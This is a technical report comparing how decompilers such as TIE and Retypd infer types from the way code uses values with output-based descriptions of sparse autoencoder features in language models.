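# Labelling by use: type inference in decompilers and output-based descriptions of neural network features

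## What does it mean to label something by how it is used?

Type inference on compiled programs means working out what kind of value a register or memory location holds when the program has no record of it. Decompilers, which translate machine code back into something close to source code, do this largely by looking at how the rest of the program uses the value. If a later instruction divides it as a signed number, it is a signed number, or at least the programmer treated it as one.

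Researchers who study the insides of language models have a similar task. They find a unit inside the network that becomes active on some texts and not on others, and they want to describe in a few words what it stands for. The usual method is to collect the texts that activate the unit and summarise what they have in common. A newer method describes the unit by its effect on the words the model produces.

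### What a compiler throws away

In C, a programmer declares a type for each variable, as in `unsigned int c` or `char *buf`. The type specifies what kind of value the variable holds and which operations the language allows on it. An `unsigned int` is a whole number that cannot be negative. A `char *` is a pointer to a character (its memory address), usually the first character in a piece of text.

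A compiler such as GCC or Clang turns this source code into instructions for the processor. It checks the program's syntax and meaning, rewrites it in an intermediate language, optimises that, generates machine code and links the pieces into one executable file (Abusabha and Hwang, 2026, *The Evolution of Binary Decompilation in the Modern Era*). The compiler uses types to reject mistakes and to choose instructions. For example, signed and unsigned division are different instructions on an x86 processor. The processor doesn't need types to run the program, so the compiler drops them. Names are lost too, unless the developer leaves the symbol and debugging tables in the file, and commercial software and malware often come without those tables. A *stripped binary* is a compiled program without variable names, function names or type information.

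*A Systematic Survey of Decompilation* (Shimane, Yoda and colleagues, 2026) describes other losses. Compilation removes comments and turns loops and if-statements into jumps. A record with several fields may survive only as a pattern of memory accesses at fixed offsets from one address.

A compiled program holds only bits, in registers and memory that have no types of their own. On an x86 machine, the 32 bits that spell "abcd" in memory are 1,684,234,849 when read as an integer, and they could also be a valid address. In *Type Inference on Executables*, Caballero and Lin (2015) compared 38 inference systems and found 8 that examine the bits themselves, for instance by checking whether they match the address of memory currently in use. Caballero and Lin warn that this method is heuristic, since an integer can have the same value as an address by accident. Of the 38 systems, 32 follow values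 as they flow through the program, and some do both.

A decompiler reverses as much of the compiler's work as it can. Hex-Rays and Ghidra, two widely used decompilers, turn machine code into assembly and then into an intermediate language, recover the branching structure and the flow of data, infer types, rebuild loops and conditionals, and print C-like code. Security analysts rely on this output to understand malware or look for vulnerabilities when they don't have the source code. Shimane and colleagues describe a decompiler as reconstructing a higher-level representation from whatever information the compiled file still holds, so the result generally isn't the original program. Machine learning now handles some decompilation tasks, such as guessing variable names, but 277 of the 394 primary studies in their survey use classical program analysis. The two approaches mix most in type recovery.

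Type inference also depends on an earlier step, deciding which registers and memory locations make up each variable. In *TIE*, a 2011 paper on a system of the same name, Lee, Avgerinos and Brumley call the two tasks variable recovery and type recovery, and consider type recovery more challenging.

### Activations, features and logits

A language model reads and writes *tokens*, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary. For each token in a text, the model keeps a vector, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers. Each layer uses these vectors to compute an update, adds it to them, and passes the sum to the next layer. Researchers call this running total the *residual stream*. The numbers in the residual stream and inside the layers while the model processes a text are called *activations*. Activations change with each text, but the model's parameters, or weights, are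 fixed after training.

After the last layer the model rescales the final vector $x$ and multiplies it by the *output matrix* $W_U$, also called the unembedding matrix, which has one row for every token in the vocabulary:

$$z = W_U \, \mathrm{LayerNorm}(x)$$

Each entry of $z$ is a *logit*, the raw score of one token. The score of "cute" is the dot product of the "cute" row of $W_U$ with the rescaled final vector, so moving the final vector in the direction of that row tends to raise the score. The softmax function turns the scores into probabilities for the next token, with the probability of token $t$ proportional to $e^{z_t}$.

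A *feature* is a neuron, or a direction in the activations, that researchers treat as one unit of meaning. Single neurons were the obvious first choice, but many respond to several unrelated things. *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025) attributes this to the network having more features to represent than neurons. If the network instead stores its features as overlapping directions, researchers have to find those directions.

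The common tool for that is the *sparse autoencoder* (SAE), a small second network that researchers train to rewrite a model's activations as a sum of a few features from a large dictionary. Given an activation vector $x$, the SAE's encoder computes one number $h_i$ for each feature, nearly all of them zero, and its decoder rebuilds

$$x \approx b + \sum_i h_i d_i$$

where $d_i$ is the fixed vector belonging to feature $i$ and $b$ is a constant. Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, used an SAE to pull a large number of interpretable features out of a transformer with a single layer. Dictionaries for larger models followed. Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Input to Output*, work with about 16,000 features per layer in Gemma-2-2B, a small open model from Google.

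The encoder determines which texts make $h_i$ positive. The vector $d_i$ is what the feature adds to the residual stream, where later layers use it. So a feature has an input end and an output end. An SAE is trained to rebuild $x$ accurately with few active features, and nothing in that objective would make the two ends look alike to a human reader.

### Sources and uses

A label for a value or a feature can draw on evidence about where it comes from and how it is used. A value comes from the instruction that produced it and is used by the instructions that consume it. A feature is activated by text and used by the model's later layers, whose combined response changes the output.

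Lee and colleagues illustrate the program side with a short C function, `foo`. It takes a pointer to some text, `buf`, and a second pointer, `out`, and writes the length of the text to the location that `out` points at. In the compiled version, `buf` is just 32 bits of memory at a fixed offset from the address in one register. The code compares those bits with zero, which is legal for both integers and pointers, then copies them into the register `eax` and from there to the top of the stack. So far, an analyst knows little more than the size of the value. The next instruction calls `strlen`, a standard C library function that counts the characters in a piece of text. (The names of functions in shared libraries usually survive stripping, because the operating system needs them to connect the program to the library.) According to its public declaration, `strlen` takes one argument, a pointer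 to characters. The analyst can therefore label `buf` a pointer to characters, because the code passes it to `strlen`.

The same call also supplies a type in the other direction, to the value it returns. `strlen` returns an unsigned integer, which the code stores at the address in `out`. Later instructions test the stored number against zero and subtract one from it. A program could do both to a signed integer, so these uses don't show whether the number is signed, but the return type of `strlen` does. Caballero and Lin describe both directions as general practice. An analysis follows an untyped value until it reaches an instruction or a function parameter of known type, and it also carries the known type of a result forward to whatever receives it.

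REWARDS, a system from 2010, infers types by watching a single run of a program, so it misses any use that doesn't occur in that run. When `buf` pointed to the text "test" in a run of `foo`, REWARDS reported `char *`. When `buf` was null, the function skipped the call to `strlen`, and REWARDS reported only "32-bit data". TIE can cover all the branches without running the program, by turning what each instruction does into constraints on the unknown types and solving them together. Even a correct type leaves out a lot, since `char *` fits a password as well as a file name.

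Liu and colleagues give a schematic example for neural networks, in which a feature becomes active on "cat" and "kitten". A researcher who reads only the activating texts will call it a cat feature. This is an *input label*, a description drawn from the text that activates the feature. If the researcher then sets the feature to a high value while the model runs (called *steering*), the model's scores for the words "cute" and "lovely" go up. An *output label*, a description drawn from the feature's effect on the model's output, would be something like "affectionate words". Liu and colleagues also report real features of this sort, including one in layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B that responds to text about tourism and promotes Malibu, Kauai and Puglia when turned up.

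*Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* (Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues, 2025) proposes two ways to collect the output evidence with little compute. VocabProj multiplies the feature's vector by the output matrix and lists the top and bottom tokens. TokenChange forces the feature on and records which tokens' scores change most.

Much labelling still starts from the input. The labelling prompt in *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* (2026) gives a language model both the text excerpts that activate a feature and the tokens that the feature promotes. It instructs the model to treat the excerpts as primary and to use the tokens, which can be noisy, only when they form a clear pattern. As an exception, a tight cluster of promoted tokens, such as one around a single city, should outrank a broader category. The prompt also distinguishes input features,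 which activate on a specific token or category, from output features, which consistently promote one, with a middle group for features that do not fit cleanly into either.

Liu and Deng (2026), in *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, object that labels built from activation patterns leave out the causal half of the account. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), which covers the storage of more features than there are dimensions, makes the distinction more formally. It separates recovering a feature's direction from samples of activations from showing that intervening on the feature changes the model's behaviour through the claimed pathway. Recovering the direction does not establish how the network uses it. This seems right, but output labels are incomplete too. They give no information about when a feature will be active, so someone who wants to use a feature as a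 detector (for medical text, say) needs the input label.

In a program, where a value comes from and how it is used are both evidence of the variable's one declared type, which the code on both sides was supposed to respect. If they conflict, the cause is something unusual, such as a deliberate conversion or a bug. In a network, a feature's source and use can support different labels, such as "cat" and "cute", that are both correct.

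### Where the comparison comes from

*Mechanistic Interpretability, Variables, and the Importance of Interpretable Bases*, an informal note by Chris Olah from June 2022, is the best-known statement of the idea that a trained network resembles a compiled program. Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to work out the computations inside a neural network, and Olah likens it to reverse engineering a binary. In his analogy, the network's parameters correspond to the binary, its architecture to the processor, its activations to the program's memory, and a neuron or feature direction to a variable. He credits Chelsea Voss and colleagues with the idea that parameters are like instructions and activations are like the variables those instructions act on.

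Olah's note also has the two-step structure that Lee and colleagues give to type recovery. A reverse engineer must first divide memory into variables and then find out what each one means. Similarly, a researcher must first break a network's activations into pieces that make sense separately, which SAEs attempt to do. On the second step, Olah says of the statement `y = x + 5` that "the meaning of y and x comes from how they're used by operations" elsewhere in the program. This is very close to the principle behind type inference, although he doesn't discuss types.

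Six months later Neel Nanda published notes from a call with Itay Yona, an expert in reverse engineering, in *Analogies between Software Reverse Engineering and Mechanistic Interpretability*. The notes compare static analysis (studying the binary without running it) to studying a network's weights, and dynamic analysis to studying the model on particular inputs. They also describe a large difference, which is that software mostly represents its inputs in standard ways that an engineer already knows, while finding the representations in a network takes a lot of effort.

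Neither text mentions type inference, and no author appears to have compared it with output labels for network features. This report introduces that comparison, which has to be supported by evidence about each method.

How closely a network resembles a program may depend on how it was made. *Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming* (2026) covers networks whose weights language models wrote directly. One of them, written by OpenAI's model Astra, plays Breakout. Two agents had to translate it into Python by analysing its weights, without running the network or any of its layers on an input, and both programs chose the same move as the network in all 49,189 test game states. The paper contrasts the explicit plan in such a network with the distributed representations of a trained one. Gemma-2-2B is a trained network, and no programmer declared what its features were for. Lee and colleagues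 could compare TIE's answers with the types in the original C programs, but a researcher with an output-based label has no original to consult and has to test the label on the model's behaviour.

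## How does TIE infer a type from the way code handles a value?

TIE gives an unknown type to every variable and every intermediate result in the program, then relates these types through equalities and inequalities. For each variable, it reports a range from the most specific type to the most general one that the code allows. Of the 38 systems that Caballero and Lin compared, TIE is the only one that reports a range. Most of the others report a single type.

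### Preparing the code

x86 machine code is awkward to analyze directly because it has hundreds of instructions, many with side effects such as setting a status flag that a later jump reads. TIE therefore first translates the program into BIL, a small intermediate language with only a few kinds of statement, such as assignments, jumps and calls. It can translate a whole file or only the instructions that a processor executed during one run. At this stage TIE has only the size of each value. For example, the value in the register `eax` has the type reg32, which means only that it is 32 bits long.

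Compilers reuse registers and memory locations for unrelated values, so a location can't have one fixed type. TIE therefore gives each value written to a register a new name. The first value written to `eax` becomes `eax1`, the next `eax2`, and so on. It also renames memory as a whole, so every store creates a new version (Mem1, Mem2, ...) and a location can have different types in different versions. Where two branches of the program meet, a merge statement, written Φ, creates a new version from the two incoming ones.

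TIE next recovers variables from the addresses that the code uses. A function keeps its arguments and local variables on the stack, at fixed distances from A, the stack pointer's value on entry. The function `foo` reads A+4 and A+8, which are its arguments `buf` and `out`, and it reads and writes A−16, which is its local variable `c`. Often an address isn't a single number, because the program computes it from other values. TIE then estimates the set of possible addresses, using a lower limit, an upper limit and a step. For example, 2[0,10] stands for 0, 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10. The estimate can be too large, as when the set {1, 2, 4} becomes 1[1,4], which also contains 3.

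TIE then assigns a type variable, written τ, to every recovered variable and every BIL expression.

### The lattice

The possible answers form a hierarchy. The notation S <: T means that S is a subtype of T, so a value of type S can safely go wherever the program expects a T. For 32-bit values the hierarchy has five levels:

- ⊤, any type at all
- reg32, any 32-bit value
- num32, a number that may or may not be signed, and ptr(α), a pointer to something of type α
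- int32 and uint32, signed and unsigned integers, both below num32
- ⊥, a contradiction

The lattice also has parallel branches for 8-bit and 16-bit values, a one-bit type for conditions, and a type for code addresses. It has no type for floating-point numbers.

Each type variable starts with the interval [⊥, ⊤], which allows any type. Lee and colleagues show in their slides how the interval narrows for an unsigned integer. Knowing the size gives [⊥, reg32], further evidence might give [uint32, num32], and enough evidence narrows it to [uint32, uint32]. A lower bound of ⊥ only means that TIE has no evidence yet to raise it. An upper bound of ⊥ would mean that the code uses the value in incompatible ways.

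The slides also use two C functions to explain why TIE doesn't just name a type. `sum` adds two integers, and `advance` moves a pointer along a piece of text by a given number of characters. Both compile to the same instructions, which load two arguments, add them and return the result. You can't tell from those instructions which function the programmer wrote, although the code that calls it might help. A tool that has to print one C type must therefore guess. Hex-Rays seems to guess `int` by default, and it printed `int` for both `out` and `c` in `foo`, where the source code has `unsigned int *` and `unsigned int`.

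### What each instruction contributes

TIE has a rule for each kind of BIL expression. The rule for a signed comparison of two n-bit values, $a <_s b$, is

$$\tau_a <: \mathrm{int}_n \quad\wedge\quad \tau_b <: \mathrm{int}_n \quad\wedge\quad \mathrm{reg1} <: \tau$$

where τ is the type of the result. The operation accepts signed integers, so the types of $a$ and $b$ can be no more general than that, and their upper bounds come down to $\mathrm{int}_n$. The operation produces a single bit, so the result's type can be no more specific than reg1, which raises its lower bound.

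TIE likewise infers that the operand and result of a negation are signed integers. But Caballero and Lin report that Yan and McCamant, who built another inference system, consider it legal to negate an unsigned value. Caballero and Lin found several disagreements of this kind and want someone to measure how many errors each rule causes.

Loading from memory gives stronger evidence. If the program loads an n-bit value from address $i$ in memory $m$, then

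$$\tau_i = \mathrm{ptr}(\tau_{m.[i]}) \quad\wedge\quad \tau = \tau_{m.[i]} \quad\wedge\quad \tau <: \mathrm{reg}_n$$

When code loads a value from memory, the address must be a pointer to the type of that memory location, and the loaded value must have that same type. Because the location and the loaded value have equal types, any type information TIE finds about one also applies to the other. Stores work the same way.

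Addition is harder, because 32-bit x86 code uses the same instruction for numbers and for pointers. The rule for $e_1 + e_2$ has three alternatives:

$$(\tau_1 <: \gamma \wedge \tau_2 <: \gamma \wedge \gamma <: \tau \wedge \gamma <: \mathrm{num32})$$
$$\vee\;(\tau_1 <: \mathrm{ptr}(\alpha) \wedge \tau_2 <: \mathrm{num32} \wedge \mathrm{ptr}(\beta) <: \tau)$$
$$\vee\;(\tau_1 <: \mathrm{num32} \wedge \tau_2 <: \mathrm{ptr}(\alpha) \wedge \mathrm{ptr}(\beta) <: \tau)$$

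A 32-bit addition either adds two numbers to give a number, or adds a number to a pointer to give a pointer. In the numeric case, γ is a type that covers both operands and carries sign information to the result. In the pointer cases, α and β can differ because the new pointer may point to something of another type. Addition at other widths can only be numeric, since pointers on this machine are 32 bits wide.

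TIE also infers structures from constants added to pointers. Suppose a structure holds a name and a size, and the program sets the size through a pointer `p`. The compiled code adds 4 to `p` and stores a number at that address. TIE concludes that `p` points to a structure with fields at offsets 0 and 4. If the code instead accesses the field directly on the stack, TIE cannot distinguish it from a separate local variable.

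TIE derives type equalities from function calls. For C library functions, it takes the argument and return types from the library's header files. For the program's own functions, it sets each argument's type equal to the matching parameter's type, so evidence found inside one function can determine a type in another.

### The function `foo`, constraint by constraint

`foo` skips the call to `strlen` if `buf` is null. It then checks the number that `out` points at. If that number isn't zero, `foo` subtracts one and puts the result in `c`. Either way, it returns `c`.

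The copy of `buf` that the code passes to `strlen` sits at the top of the stack, at A−44. A copy gives an equality, and so does a call:

$$\tau_{\mathrm{Mem2}.[4]} = \tau_{\mathrm{Mem2}.[-44]} = \mathrm{ptr}(\mathrm{int8})$$

(TIE writes C's `char` as int8.) This pins both ends of the interval for `buf`, and the evidence is a use.

`strlen` returns a uint32, which the code stores at the address in `out`. The location `*out` therefore has type uint32, and `out` has type ptr(uint32), so its interval also narrows to a single type. TIE infers that `out` is a pointer because the code uses it as an address, and it gets "unsigned" from the return type of `strlen`.

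`c` depends on what happens after the branches meet. The program may have come through the branch that called `strlen`, where `*out` is a uint32, or it may have skipped the call, in which case `*out` holds whatever was there before and TIE knows nothing about it. The program loads the merged value into `eax6`, subtracts one to get `eax7`, and stores that in `c`. For the subtraction, Lee and colleagues give

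$$\tau_{\mathrm{eax6}} <: \gamma \quad\wedge\quad \tau_{\mathtt{0x1}} <: \gamma \quad\wedge\quad \gamma <: \tau_{\mathrm{eax7}} \quad\wedge\quad \gamma <: \mathrm{num32}$$

The type uint32 passes up this chain, from `eax6` to γ to `eax7`, and becomes the lower bound of `c`. The upper bound of num32 on γ doesn't carry over to `eax7`, because the type of `eax7` only has to be at least as general as γ. `foo` does nothing with `c` except return it, so only the size of `c` limits its type from above, and TIE reports the interval [uint32, reg32].

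The paper's rule for merges, which this derivation uses, looks reversed. It makes the merged value a subtype of each incoming value. Read literally, it gives `eax6` an upper bound of uint32 but leaves its lower bound at ⊥, so `c` would get no useful lower bound from it. The published interval follows if the incoming values are subtypes of the merged one, which is the usual direction, so this is probably a mistake in the printed rule.

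### Evidence from both sides

Lee and colleagues say their method infers types from how the binary code uses values. In the rules, this includes both the operations that take a value as an operand and the operations that produce it. When a value is an operand, the operation limits how general its type can be, which lowers the upper bound. When a value is a result, the operation limits how specific its type can be, which raises the lower bound. Equalities move both bounds at once, which is how a use gave `buf` a lower bound.

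A C programmer reading the output wants one type, so TIE has to choose from the interval. It picks the lower bound, or the upper bound if the lower one is ⊥. For `c` this correctly gives uint32, or `unsigned int`. Lee and colleagues used this heuristic because it gave the most accurate results, and they found that the declared types were usually closer to the lower bound. So when the two kinds of evidence give different bounds, TIE's choice tends to reflect where the value came from. Looking only at the later uses of `c` would have given reg32.

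### Solving the constraints

The solver handles equalities first, then subtype constraints, then conjunctions, and finally disjunctions such as the three-way rule for addition.

The solver handles equalities by unification. Given τ = uint32, it replaces τ with uint32 everywhere else. If both sides are pointers, it equates the types they point to, and if both are records, it equates the matching fields. If the two sides can't be equal, as with int32 = ptr(α), it drops the constraint and continues. Lee and colleagues do this so that one contradiction doesn't leave the whole program without types. However, the dropped constraint may have been the correct one, and the result can depend on which of the conflicting constraints the solver reached first.

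For subtype constraints the solver keeps a list of every relation it knows and extends it by transitivity. The slides work through the chain

$$\mathrm{int32} <: a <: b <: \mathrm{num32}$$

Both variables start at [⊥, ⊤]. From $b <: \mathrm{num32}$, the solver lowers the upper bound of $b$ to num32, and because $a$ lies below $b$, it lowers the upper bound of $a$ as well. From $\mathrm{int32} <: a$, it raises the lower bound of $a$ to int32, then the lower bound of $b$. Both end at [int32, num32]. The solver also drops any constraint that would make a type variable a subtype of itself through other variables.

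For a disjunction, the solver tries each alternative and rejects any that leads to a contradiction in a variable's type. For example, if the program elsewhere uses one operand of an addition as an address, the solver rejects the alternative in which both operands are numbers. When several alternatives survive, as they do for `sum` and `advance`, TIE merges them into one looser answer that covers them all. Keeping a separate solution for each would make the number of solutions grow exponentially with the number of ambiguous additions.

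### Typing from an execution trace

REWARDS, the system that Lee and colleagues used as their main research comparison, infers types from a single run of the program. Lin, Zhang and Xu, in *Automatic Reverse Engineering of Data Structures from Binary Execution*, call a point where the program reveals a type a *type sink*. Type sinks are calls to the operating system, calls to standard library functions, and instructions that only make sense for one type, such as floating-point addition. For each memory location, REWARDS records the types found so far and the other locations that should share them. When the program reaches a sink, REWARDS assigns the type to the operand and everything linked to it, including variables that the program copied earlier.

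In one example, a program copies a global variable `g1` into a local variable `l1`, then copies `l1` into another, `l2`. None of them has a type yet. Much later the program passes `g1` to `strcpy`, which copies text, and REWARDS labels all three `char *`. If `l1` and `l2` no longer exist by then, REWARDS resolves their types from a log after the run ends. Because programs reuse stack addresses, REWARDS also timestamps each record so that it doesn't give the type to an unrelated variable now stored at the same address.

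Every address in a trace is a known number, which is a large advantage. Lin and colleagues compared REWARDS's results with the declared types in ten Linux utilities. REWARDS was right for 97% of the stack data that the runs exercised, all of the heap data (memory the program requests while running), and over 85% of the global data. These figures leave out functions that never ran and count the unused bytes of a buffer as correct. The programs also ran thousands of times slower than normal, or worse.

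Slowinska, Stancescu and Bos object in *Howard* that REWARDS can only recover data that reaches a known call, which is a small part of what a program holds. The objection is slightly unfair, because REWARDS also counts type-revealing instructions as sinks, though these usually reveal less than a library call does. Howard instead uses the way a program accesses memory, and labels something an array if the code steps through it like one. It also follows actual runs, so it depends on code coverage. Slowinska and colleagues use a separate tool, KLEE, to generate inputs that exercise more of the program.

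### How well it works

Lee and colleagues tested TIE on 87 programs from coreutils, a collection of basic Linux commands such as `ls`, `cp` and `sort`, compiled for 32-bit x86. They compiled the programs with debugging information, which records the declared types, but used that information only to score TIE's answers.

They proposed two measures. An answer is *conservative* if the declared type lies inside the reported interval:

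$$B_\downarrow <: \tau_{\mathrm{src}} <: B_\uparrow$$

A tool could always pass this test by answering [⊥, ⊤], so the evaluation needs a second measure, *distance*, which counts the levels in the lattice between the declared type and the single type the tool settles on. If neither is a subtype of the other, the distance is 4, the maximum. For `c`, declared `unsigned int`, an answer of uint32 has distance 0, reg32 has distance 2, and Hex-Rays' answer of int32 has distance 4. A wrong guess therefore gets a larger distance than a vague answer. For structures, the distance is the average distance of the fields plus a penalty for a wrong number of fields. A record with one int32 field is at distance 1 from a record with an int32 and a uint32.

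Hex-Rays doesn't report intervals, so Lee and colleagues converted each of its answers τ into [⊥, τ]. This conversion favours Hex-Rays, but the interval still excludes the declared type when Hex-Rays guesses int32 for an unsigned variable. Measured by distance, TIE was 28% more precise than Hex-Rays when it analysed each function separately, and 38% more precise when it passed evidence between functions. For structures, TIE's intervals contained the declared type 90% of the time, while Hex-Rays' intervals did so less than 45% of the time. Where TIE's bounds were wrong, a leading cause was type errors in the original programs, such as one in `getlimits`.

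The comparison with REWARDS covers five of the programs. A single run gave types to only about 9% of the variables. The table shows the averages.

| Method | Variables typed | Conservative | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| TIE on one run | 8.73% | 1.00 | 1.15 |
| REWARDS on one run | 8.73% | 0.59 | 2.19 |
| REWARDS without its default guess | 8.73% | 0.98 | 1.53 |
| TIE on the whole program | 100% | 0.93 | 1.57 |

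REWARDS did badly largely because it labels a value an unsigned integer when it has no evidence of its type. When Lee and colleagues modified it to report only the size in such cases, the distance fell from 2.19 to 1.53, closing more than half of the gap to TIE. TIE's richer rules presumably account for the rest.

The last row matters most for the argument about static analysis. Lin and colleagues followed a run because they considered it very hard to trace data through a binary without running it. TIE's distance over all the variables was almost the same as that of the modified REWARDS over 9% of them, though the variables that a short run reaches may be easier or harder to type than the rest. TIE also did better on a trace than on the whole program (1.15 against 1.57), as one would expect if estimating addresses reduces accuracy.

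This is good evidence that constraints beat guessing on programs of this kind, but weaker evidence about programs in general. Coreutils are small C tools that often call the C library, where TIE has declared types to start from. Caballero and Lin's comparison lists no measurement of TIE's running time, and the system was never released, so others couldn't easily repeat the test. The paper on SecondWrite, a later system, reports the same two measures but on different programs, and Caballero and Lin consider comparing the two systems' results unfair.

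### Where it breaks down

TIE has no recursive types, which are types that refer to themselves. A linked list needs one because each record contains a pointer to another record of the same kind. When the solver meets a constraint like α = ptr(α), it raises a type error and abandons the solution it was building. Lists and trees are common in C, and *Polymorphic Type Inference for Machine Code* (Noonan, Loginov and Cok, 2016) cites earlier work that found the lack of recursive types to be an important source of imprecision in decompilation.

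TIE also depends on its estimates of which addresses overlap. If the program stores to an address somewhere in [0, 100] and later loads from one in [2, 4], the two addresses may or may not be the same, but TIE equates their types anyway. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that this is imprecise and can put the declared type outside the type interval that TIE infers, but they report that in practice the intervals were typically right more than 90% of the time.

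A less visible weakness is that TIE's printed rules use subtyping only for operations and merges, while copies, stores and calls give equalities. Smith (2024), in *BinSub*, credits TIE with improving on earlier systems that used only equalities, and gives an example of what equalities get wrong. To call `f(NULL, 0)`, a compiler may set `eax` to zero and push it onto the stack twice, once as a pointer and once as an integer. An analysis that equates both arguments with `eax` also equates them with each other. Subtyping can avoid this because it lets a value flow into two places whose types differ. TIE would make the same mistake under its printed rules, and its solver would have to drop a constraint.

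Where TIE does use subtyping, it can lose type information when a program uses pointers. The solver concludes S <: T from ptr(S) <: ptr(T). Suppose a pointer `p` of type ptr(S) flows into a pointer `q` of type ptr(T), and the program then stores an unsigned integer through `q`. The store raises the lower bound of T to uint32, but lower bounds never pass down from T to S. The store therefore doesn't help TIE infer the type of a value later read from the same location through `p`. Smith attributes the problem to using one type for both reads and writes through a pointer.

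The decompilers most analysts use don't infer types this way by default. Smith writes that Ghidra and IDA, which includes Hex-Rays, still copy types from a called function to its callers by equality. This is simple and fast, and it works well when a program calls many functions with known types. But analysts have to work out by hand any type that the program defines itself.

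## How does Retypd describe a value by what can be done with it?

Retypd keeps TIE's subtype constraints but defines a type as a record of *capabilities*, the things that code can do with a value, such as loading through it, storing through it or calling it. In TIE, a type is a position in a small fixed hierarchy, such as num32 or ptr(α). Noonan and colleagues, who built Retypd at the software company GrammaTech, chose to use capabilities after cataloguing patterns in compiled C and C++ that earlier systems handled badly.

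### Constraints from instructions

The 2016 paper concentrates on five capability labels.

| Label | What a value with this label allows |
|---|---|
| .load | code can read memory through it |
| .store | code can write memory through it |
| .σN@k | code can access an N-bit field at offset k |
| .in_L | code can call it with an input in location L |
| .out_L | code can call it and find an output in location L |

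Labels can be chained. If P is the type variable of a pointer `p`, then P.load.σ32@4 is the type of the 32-bit field four bytes past the address in `p`. Each basic kind of statement produces subtype constraints, which Retypd writes with the symbol ⊑.

| Statement | Constraint |
|---|---|
| Copy, `x := y` | Y ⊑ X |
| Load, `x := *p` | P.load.σ32@0 ⊑ X |
| Store, `*q := y` | Y ⊑ Q.store.σ32@0 |
| Call, `y := f(x)` | X ⊑ F.in and F.out ⊑ Y |

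Each constraint represents a value moving from one place to another, with the source's type on the left and the destination's type on the right. A variable's sources and uses therefore change its bounds as they do in TIE.

TIE's published rules turn copies, stores and calls into equalities. Noonan and colleagues also began with equalities and found that one mistake could spoil types throughout a program. For example, compilers often reserve four bytes of stack space with the instruction `push ecx`, whatever the register `ecx` holds. If the analysis mistakes `ecx` for an argument of the function, an equality gives one type to all the unrelated values that the function's callers left in that register. The team wrote special rules to contain such errors, but moved to subtyping when those rules took up a disproportionate part of the analysis.

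Retypd also ignores some operations that look like evidence of a value's type. Programs sometimes keep a flag in the lowest two bits of a pointer, which are free when every address is a multiple of four. To get the address back, the code clears those bits with an AND operation. Retypd treats this AND as a plain copy instead of inferring that the value is an integer. It also doesn't infer an integer from `xor eax, eax`, which is a short way to set a register to zero.

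When a program adds two values of unknown type, Retypd records a constraint linking the types of the two operands and the result, then fills in the unknown types when it has enough information. If one operand is a pointer, the other must be an integer and the result a pointer. If the result is an integer, both operands must be integers.

### Why one kind of pointer is not enough

TIE can lose type information when code copies a pointer and then writes through the copy. Noonan and colleagues use two tiny programs to show that any single pointer type has this problem.

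- Program f runs `p = q; *p = x; y = *q`.
- Program g runs `p = q; *q = x; y = *p`.

In both, `p` and `q` hold the same address, so the value of `x` ends up in `y`. A sound analysis should therefore derive X ⊑ Y for both. Suppose `p` has type Ptr(α) and `q` has type Ptr(β). The copy gives Ptr(β) ⊑ Ptr(α), and the other statements give

$$f:\; X \sqsubseteq \alpha,\;\; \beta \sqsubseteq Y \qquad\qquad g:\; X \sqsubseteq \beta,\;\; \alpha \sqsubseteq Y$$

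The analysis now needs a rule that relates α and β. Under a *covariant* rule, a more specific pointer points to a more specific type, so β ⊑ α. This links X to Y in g but not in f. A *contravariant* rule gives α ⊑ β instead, which links X to Y in f but not in g. Setting α equal to β works for both programs, but then no pointer type can be a proper subtype of another. That rules out a very common case in C++, where a function that expects a pointer to a base class accepts a pointer to a derived class.

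The trouble is that reading and writing place opposite demands on a pointer. If `q` can stand in for `p`, then whatever code reads through `q` must be acceptable where it expected to read through `p`. Whatever code could write through `p`, it must also be able to write through `q`. Retypd therefore makes .load covariant and .store contravariant, and adds a rule that what code stores through a pointer is a subtype of what it loads through that pointer:

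$$Q.\mathrm{store} \sqsubseteq Q.\mathrm{load}$$

With these rules, the copy Q ⊑ P is enough for both programs:

$$f:\; X \sqsubseteq P.\mathrm{store} \sqsubseteq Q.\mathrm{store} \sqsubseteq Q.\mathrm{load} \sqsubseteq Y$$
$$g:\; X \sqsubseteq Q.\mathrm{store} \sqsubseteq Q.\mathrm{load} \sqsubseteq P.\mathrm{load} \sqsubseteq Y$$

The code in `f` never stores through `q` directly, but `q` still has a `.store` capability because Retypd requires two types in a subtype relation to have the same capabilities.

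Some ordinary programming languages have the same problem. Java treats arrays as covariant, so a program can pass an array of strings where a function expects an array of general objects. If the function then puts a number into the array, the program fails while running.

### A linked list of open files

Noonan and colleagues illustrate the whole method with a C function called `close_last`. It receives a pointer to a linked list whose nodes each hold a pointer to the next node, `next`, and an integer, `handle`. The function follows the `next` pointers to the last node, passes that node's `handle` to the system function `close`, and returns the result.

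In the compiled version, the function copies its argument from the stack into the register `edx`. Call the type of `edx` τ and the type of the whole function F. The copy gives

$$F.\mathrm{in}_{\mathrm{stack0}} \sqsubseteq \tau$$

A loop then loads the 32 bits at the address in `edx` into `eax`. If they aren't zero, it copies `eax` back into `edx` and repeats. The load gives τ.load.σ32@0 ⊑ eax and the copy gives eax ⊑ τ, so together

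$$\tau.\mathrm{load}.\sigma32@0 \sqsubseteq \tau$$

The first field of the record that τ points to can be used as a τ. This is a recursive type, which TIE couldn't represent, and it follows from just a load and a copy inside a loop.

After the loop, the code loads the field at offset 4, places it on the stack and jumps to `close`. Retypd has a prepared description of `close`, as it does for other known library functions. According to this description, the argument is an integer that serves as a file descriptor, the number by which a program refers to an open file. The result is an integer with the tag #SuccessZ, which presumably refers to the convention that zero means success. This gives

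$$\tau.\mathrm{load}.\sigma32@4 \sqsubseteq \mathrm{int} \wedge \#\mathrm{FileDescriptor}$$
$$\mathrm{int} \vee \#\mathrm{SuccessZ} \sqsubseteq F.\mathrm{out}_{\mathrm{eax}}$$

The field must be a subtype of both int and #FileDescriptor, and the function's output must be a supertype of both int and #SuccessZ. The stack slot that holds the list pointer when the function begins later holds the file descriptor, which is an integer. Retypd keeps the two values apart by tracking which write each read depends on.

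Retypd then prints a C structure with a pointer to the same structure at offset 0 and an `int` at offset 4, with the comment #FileDescriptor. The parameter of `close_last` becomes a `const` pointer to this structure, because the function only reads through it.

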